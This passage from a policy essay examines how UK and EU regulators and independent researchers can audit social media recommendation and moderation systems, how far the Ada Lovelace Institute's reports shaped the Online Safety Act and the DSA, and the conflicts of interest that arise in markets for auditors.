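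Language models inside the platforms also make auditing harder. Grok's labels don't follow a rule that anyone can read in the code. Grok may also label the same post differently if an auditor runs it again, so the auditor needs the labels that X stored at the time.

### Policies, processes and outcomes

Code is only part of the evidence a regulator needs. In its November 2020 briefing, the Ada Lovelace Institute divided the evidence into policies, processes and outcomes. Policies are the company's rules, such as what counts as harmful content and what should happen to it. Processes are how software and staff apply the rules, including how much the company spends on moderators and which languages they cover. Outcomes include how much harmful content users see, how much the company removes and how many people appeal.

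A regulator needs all three because a problem with one may not be visible in another. A platform may ban self-harm videos (policy) but have few moderators who read Welsh or Polish (process), so children who use those languages see more of the videos (outcome). The regulator could find the problem in the outcome data and use the process evidence to help explain it.

The briefing listed seven ways to obtain this evidence. All of them depend on the company to some degree, and a company could use any of them to mislead an inspector.

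| Means of access | How a company could mislead | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Supply a strict policy that moderators don't follow | Compare it with a sample of their decisions |
| The company's own metrics | Publish only flattering figures | Ask for the raw data and recalculate |
| API for the inspector | Return data that differ from what users see | Compare with accounts the company can't identify |
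| Datasets | Select untypical posts or an untypical period | Let the inspector draw the sample |
| Staff interviews | Send well-rehearsed staff, or put pressure on them | Choose the interviewees and protect them |
| Code | Supply an old version, or omit settings and models | Compare its output with records from the live system |
| Tests set by the inspector | Run them on a version adjusted to pass | Repeat them from outside without warning |

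Metrics can be true and still mislead. Suppose users report 100 self-harm videos and the platform removes 95 of them. It can truthfully say it removes 95% of reported videos, but if another 900 went unreported, it removed only 9.5% of the total. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) warns that vaguely worded disclosure rules let companies choose statistics that suit them.

A company can also give incomplete evidence without meaning to. Its engineers may not fully understand how their system behaves, and a dataset or a copy of the code goes out of date as the platform changes.

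### The powers the reports asked for and the powers in law

In 2020 the Institute asked for compulsory inspection powers backed by fines, access to all three kinds of evidence, the right to use outside experts, and the power to make platforms give academics data for public-interest research. In 2021 it added explicit powers to carry out technical audits and monitor platforms over time. In September that year, it told Parliament that the draft Online Safety Bill did not allow such monitoring.

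Regulators now have most of these powers. In the UK they come from the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. In the EU they come from the DSA, under which the European Commission supervises platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Request | UK | EU, for the largest platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on policies, processes and outcomes | Ofcom can demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including information the company has to generate | The Commission can demand information, including explanations of how recommendation systems work |
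| Interviews | Ofcom can compel them during an investigation | The Commission can interview people who consent, and question staff during an inspection |
| Technical audits | Ofcom can watch systems and tests remotely, enter premises and carry out an audit | The Commission can inspect premises and require access to algorithms and explanations of them |
| Monitoring over time | No separate power, but Ofcom can send repeated demands | The Commission can order access to databases and algorithms |
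| Outside experts | Ofcom can require a report by a "skilled person" at the company's expense | The Commission can appoint experts, and platforms must pay for an independent audit every year |
| Data for independent researchers | Only if ministers make regulations | Yes, under conditions |

Remote viewing is the UK power closest to the methods in the 2021 report. Ofcom can order a platform to demonstrate its algorithms in real time, or to run a test that Ofcom has designed while Ofcom watches. It could have the platform set up an account that its software classifies as a 13-year-old's and show the recommendations that account receives. An outside auditor using a sock puppet account can only guess how the platform has classified it. But Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice and the platform runs the test, so it would be sensible to repeat the test from outside.

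Both laws also punish deception. In the UK, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom materially false information in response to a demand. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual worldwide turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The maximum fine for breaching the main duties is 6% of turnover in the EU, and the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide revenue in the UK.

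Under the DSA, the company chooses its annual auditor, subject to rules on independence, and may prefer a lenient one. Ofcom can itself choose the skilled person who reports on a company and make the company pay, but nothing requires such a report every year.

The largest difference concerns independent researchers. The DSA lets them apply for data that a platform doesn't publish, if they need it to study systemic risks such as harm to minors. Detailed rules have applied since 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence from commercial interests, their funding and their plans to protect the data. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information,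 including trade secrets. A platform that asks for changes must also propose an alternative.

The 2025 rules give examples of what researchers might request, including data on recommendations, content moderation and tests of new features. Bekavac and Mayer note that the DSA neither mentions nor excludes source code. Researchers could use Bekavac and Mayer's list of 13 gaps to decide what to ask X for, starting with the real values of the 30 weights.

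The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the Secretary of State to make regulations requiring platforms to provide information for online safety research, but the Act itself gives researchers no right of this kind. Without such regulations, researchers have to rely on what platforms choose to offer.

### Platforms that obstruct independent auditors

The Institute also wanted regulators to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits. Its evidence to Parliament cited two cases, both involving Facebook.

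In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies and campaigns on automated systems, launched a browser add-on that copied volunteers' Instagram feeds to study how Instagram ranked posts. More than 1,500 people downloaded it, according to Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook*. Facebook, which owned Instagram, said the project broke Instagram's terms and threatened "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the problem. AlgorithmWatch shut the project down in 2021.

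Shortly before, Facebook had suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising and disinformation on the platform. The researchers told Gizmodo that Facebook had first warned them in October 2020, but suspended their accounts just hours after learning that they would also study its role in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Facebook said it had privacy concerns about the Instagram project. These may have been a pretext, but a volunteer's feed does contain posts by other people who haven't agreed to share them. A law that penalised every attempt to block data collection would also protect companies that harvest personal data for profit. A law to protect auditors would therefore have to define which auditors it covers and how they must handle the data.

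The Online Safety Act penalises a company that obstructs Ofcom or refuses to help a skilled person, but not one that shuts down a project like AlgorithmWatch's.

The DSA provides some of this access. Platforms must not hamper their annual auditors, and must give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to publicly accessible data. Bekavac and Mayer report that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. AlgorithmWatch's project might still not qualify, because it copied personalised feeds from volunteers' accounts, and such feeds may not count as publicly accessible.

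## How far the reports changed what regulators and auditors do

Regulators in the UK and the EU now have most of the powers that the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for, but the Institute may have had little to do with it. The evidence of its reports' influence is strongest for citations, weaker for the adoption of their terms, and weakest for changes in how regulators acted.

### Citations, meetings and a letter to Parliament

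The Ada Lovelace Institute's own list of the 2020 report's effects includes citations in two documents: a joint letter calling on the European Commission to provide for regulatory inspection of algorithms, and a paper by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The Institute also claims that the report led five civil society organisations, including Demos and the Open Rights Group, to write of "inspection" rather than "audit" in a joint briefing. That would be a larger effect than a citation, but the briefing was confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

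The Institute and the CMA influenced each other. The CMA's *Algorithms* (2021), published in January, launched a programme to work with other regulators and industry to determine how to audit algorithms. The Institute's *Response to the Competition and Markets Authority call for information* (2021), sent in March, described The Markup's Citizen Browser, recommended paid national panels as an extension of the CMA's mystery shopping, and proposed that regulators build up datasets for use in many investigations. The Institute used all of these ideas again in its work on social media later that year.

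The 2021 report in turn cites the CMA's paper for its description of a code audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute took its doubts about finding harm in code from Sandvig and colleagues, not from the CMA. Staff from the CMA and Ofcom took part in a workshop that the Institute and Reset ran at a research conference in 2021. This much contact makes it hard to say who influenced whom.

If the reports influenced the law, they most likely did so through a letter to Parliament. In September 2021, three months before it published the second report, the Ada Lovelace Institute described all six methods to the committee examining the draft Online Safety Bill, with examples of how Ofcom might use them. Legislators could still change the Bill at that point, and by spring 2022 it included a specific power for Ofcom to carry out audits.

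The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the Act, but it was one of at least a hundred submissions, and the draft Bill already provided for reports by a "skilled person". More distinctively, the Institute wanted Ofcom to be able to make platforms give outside auditors data or APIs, and to fine platforms that disrupted the auditors' work. It also wanted citizens' juries, or review boards with members of the public, to help define some harms. The Act doesn't penalise platforms for disrupting independent audits, and gives researchers no right to data. If the letter had been decisive, we would expect the Act to include more of these requests.

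The clearest case of someone building on the 2021 report comes from Germany, where Meßmer and Degeling (2023) set out a procedure for auditing platforms under the DSA in *Auditing Recommender Systems*. They adapted their list of methods from the Institute and from Sandvig and colleagues. They grouped scraping, API audits and sock puppets as "automated audits", and extended code audits to cover data and models. They also added document audits, which use sources such as transparency reports and leaked files, and architecture audits, which examine how a platform's systems work together and what happens when the platform introduces a new one.

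Their example of an architecture audit is an experiment by Twitter. When the company introduced a personalised timeline in 2016, it kept a control group of users on the old one. Its researchers later compared the groups and found that the new timeline amplified mainstream right-wing posts more than mainstream left-wing ones. They couldn't explain why, though a later study using scraped data suggested that more people interacted with the right-wing posts, some of them to mock the authors.

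A platform can assign a feature to real users at random and measure its effects on them. None of the Institute's six methods quite covers this experiment, which is a serious omission. Usually only the platform can run it, so a regulator would need the power to order such a test or to see the results of past ones.

### Whose terms caught on

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is made up of four British regulators: the CMA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority. Its 2022 discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms: the existing landscape, role of regulators and future outlook*, used "audit" for every kind of assessment, the broad usage that the 2020 report had tried to replace. The paper then divided audits into governance, empirical and technical ones.

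| What the auditor does | The Institute's term | The four regulators' term |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a company's rules, records and oversight | Part of a regulatory inspection | Governance audit |
| Compares inputs and outputs, for example with sock puppets | Bias audit (2020); one kind of technical audit (2021) | Empirical audit |
| Examines code, data or models | Code audit, another kind of technical audit (2021) | Technical audit |
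| Combines several of these to check compliance | Regulatory inspection | Audit |

The two uses of "technical audit" could cause confusion, because an audit in the Institute's sense might involve nothing more intrusive than a survey of a platform's users, while one in the regulators' sense would probably involve examining the platform's code or training data.

The regulators knew the Institute's work but apparently preferred their own vocabulary. They held a workshop with the Institute while preparing the paper, and cited the Institute's 2020 report for the term "bias audit", which they took to mean a test for any suspected harm. But they credited their three-part division to Sandvig and colleagues and several other sources, and none of their notes cites the Institute's 2021 report.

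The Institute's terms had more influence among academics. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) took the term "regulatory inspection" from the 2020 report and based their table of audit types partly on that report. They adapted the term to allow for inspections before a system is in use as well as after. However, their paper is about audits by researchers and civil society, and they left the role of regulators' own audits for others to study.

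### What regulators did

Regulators were already using some of the six methods before the Institute described them. In 2019 the Advertising Standards Authority, which regulates advertising in the UK, created online avatars, which were effectively sock puppets, to find out whether children were seeing gambling ads. In its case against Google's shopping service, the European Commission simulated swapping the positions of search results to see whether the number of clicks changed. The CMA had used mystery shoppers in 2017. So the reports may have encouraged regulators to use these methods more, but did not introduce them.

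The fullest example in the DRCF's paper is the CMA's investigation of Google's Privacy Sandbox. Google planned to remove third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people across websites, from its Chrome browser and offer its own replacements. The CMA was concerned that this would harm competition in digital advertising, and Google made commitments to address the concern. The commitments provided for three kinds of check:

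- A monitoring trustee would examine Google's internal processes, including how it kept data separate and recorded important design decisions.
- Google and the CMA would test the replacements with other companies and measure effects such as changes in publishers' revenue.
- Functional tests would establish whether each new API worked as Google intended.

This is close to regulatory inspection as described in the 2020 report, because the CMA used several kinds of evidence to check a company against specific promises. But the CMA worked under competition law, and the DRCF's account of the case doesn't mention the Institute.

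Ofcom spent years preparing for the Online Safety Act. By September 2023 it employed nearly 50 specialists in data science and machine learning, according to the DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023). They had run internal trials of algorithmic assessments, including one of a method for assessing age-estimation software, and had built models to help Ofcom understand how well content moderation technology works. Such expertise is at least as important as legal power, since a regulator can't make much use of a platform's code or data without people who understand them.

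In January 2025, the European Commission used its new powers to ask X for internal documents about its recommendation system and recent changes to it. It also ordered X to keep documents about future changes until the end of the year, and requested access to some of X's commercial APIs to examine content moderation and how accounts go viral. These demands combined at least two of the means of access in the Institute's 2020 briefing, internal documents and an API. The Commission fined X that December, but not over its recommendations.

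The 2021 report can't have been the source of the DSA's basic design, because the Commission had proposed the law a year earlier. The 2020 report might have had some effect through the joint letter to the Commission, but the Institute's list doesn't include the Commission's response. In their own accounts, the regulators don't credit the Institute for their choice of method in any of these cases. This is only weak evidence against its influence, since officials rarely record which reports or workshops influenced them.

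### Choosing what to test

A regulator can't tell from a list of methods which risks to investigate. This is a problem under the DSA because the law describes risks broadly, such as negative effects on elections or on people's mental well-being. Regulators can't use sock puppets to test for harm to mental well-being until someone specifies what that harm would look like on a particular platform.

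Meßmer and Degeling fill this gap with what they call risk scenarios. Their procedure has four steps: study the platform and decide whom to involve, define and rank the scenarios, choose and carry out measurements, and report the results. A scenario specifies who might be harmed and how, which part of the platform is involved, and what might follow. In one example, a timeline recommends an excessive amount of self-harm content to a young adult in a personal crisis, which could worsen a wider mental health crisis among young adults.

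Naming the part of the platform matters because platforms rarely have just one recommendation system. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six features on YouTube that recommend content, including the homepage, the search page and autoplay, each with its own development team. An auditor who tests only the search page could miss a serious problem with autoplay.

To choose between scenarios, Meßmer and Degeling rank each one as high or normal priority, based on how many people it affects, whether the harm is reversible, what remedies exist and what the platform already does about it. Many risk assessments multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. Meßmer and Degeling reject this because they think it is impossible to estimate the probabilities objectively, and borderline cynical to put a number on damage to someone's self-esteem.

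Suppose a platform recommends a fake medicine to a vulnerable person, who takes it and is poisoned. This may happen to very few people, but the harm is irreversible, so this scenario gets high priority. Ads that make people insecure about their bodies get normal priority on most platforms, because other media carry the same risk, but may get high priority on a platform devoted to fashion. These judgments are reasonable, but other auditors could disagree. A two-level ranking also gives little guidance to an auditor who has 20 high-priority scenarios and enough money to test three.

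The Institute left the definition of harm to Parliament and the public, and never claimed that its list would settle what to test. In its 2021 report, it assumed that the regulator would compare content moderation with the platform's own risk assessment and targets, or check recommendations for a particular kind of content, such as terrorist material or health misinformation. It had also noticed the problem of multiple systems by March 2021, when it asked, without answering, whether an inspector should look at a whole platform, one algorithm or something in between.

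The scenario approach complements the Institute's list, because an auditor can use a scenario to decide what to measure and the list to decide how to measure it. Showing that content hurt someone is harder, and neither is enough to do it. Meßmer and Degeling point out that proving a platform spreads content about suicide doesn't prove that it damaged anyone's mental health. Proving that also requires psychological or sociological research.

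### Who pays the auditor

The Institute told Parliament that regulators might not have the capacity to audit every company, and recommended a market of independent auditors that platforms could use. Critics of such markets fear that auditors will try to please the companies that pay them.

In its letter, the Institute cited an article about HireVue, a company that assesses job candidates, as evidence that some audits had misled the public. But in the next paragraph, it named ORCAA, the firm that had audited HireVue, as a notable auditing firm. HireVue said the audit had found no bias in its assessments, but according to the DRCF's 2022 paper, the two firms had reportedly agreed to examine only one use of the software, which did not involve its controversial facial analysis. ORCAA may have done this narrow job well, but a client who helps set the scope of an audit can later describe the result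 as if it covered everything.

Academic auditors can face the same criticism. Researchers at Northeastern University audited Pymetrics, which also screens job candidates, and arranged in advance that they could report their findings publicly. Meßmer and Degeling note that critics still saw a conflict of interest, because the company had funded the study and the audit covered only technical questions.

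Terzis and colleagues expect the large accounting firms to dominate audits under the DSA. In 2017 the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audited 497 of the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500 index. The EU's rules on conflicts of interest explicitly allow a firm that audits a platform's accounts to audit its compliance with the DSA too. Terzis and colleagues doubt that a firm would readily publish a damning report on the algorithms of a company that also pays it for financial audits.

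The rules also favour the company by letting it propose the benchmarks that the auditor will judge it against. An auditor who thinks the benchmarks need improvement can still give a verdict of "positive with comments". Auditors may also leave out anything they were unable to audit, as long as they explain why. Terzis and colleagues worry that auditors will use this exception to avoid the hardest questions, such as a platform's effects on society. The rules do create incentives to do this, but the prediction is based on the text of the rules, not on completed audits.

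The Institute's proposal included a partial safeguard, since Ofcom could order an audit by a firm it had vetted and approved. But if a platform can choose from a list of approved firms, it can still choose the most lenient, and the firms know this. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the auditor and set the scope, even if the company pays. Ofcom can already do this with a skilled person's report, although it can also let the company nominate someone for Ofcom to approve.

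*Auditing Work* (2024), by researchers from the Institute and other organisations, studied an existing audit market through interviews with 16 people involved in New York City's law on hiring algorithms. It concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits, partly because it did not clearly define an independent auditor. This left auditors, software suppliers and employers to work out the rules for themselves.

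Terzis and colleagues suggest some easier improvements. Regulators could publish lists of the information that every auditor should receive, and auditors could report what they asked for and did not get. The second would be particularly useful because readers could then tell whether an auditor found no problem or never saw the relevant data.

A similar problem has arisen at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Terzis and colleagues named METR and Apollo Research, which test such models, as likely entrants to the audit market. They also reported that METR, formerly ARC Evals, had partnered with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems. An evaluator that gets its access through an agreement with the company, rather than by statute, also has a reason to keep the company happy.
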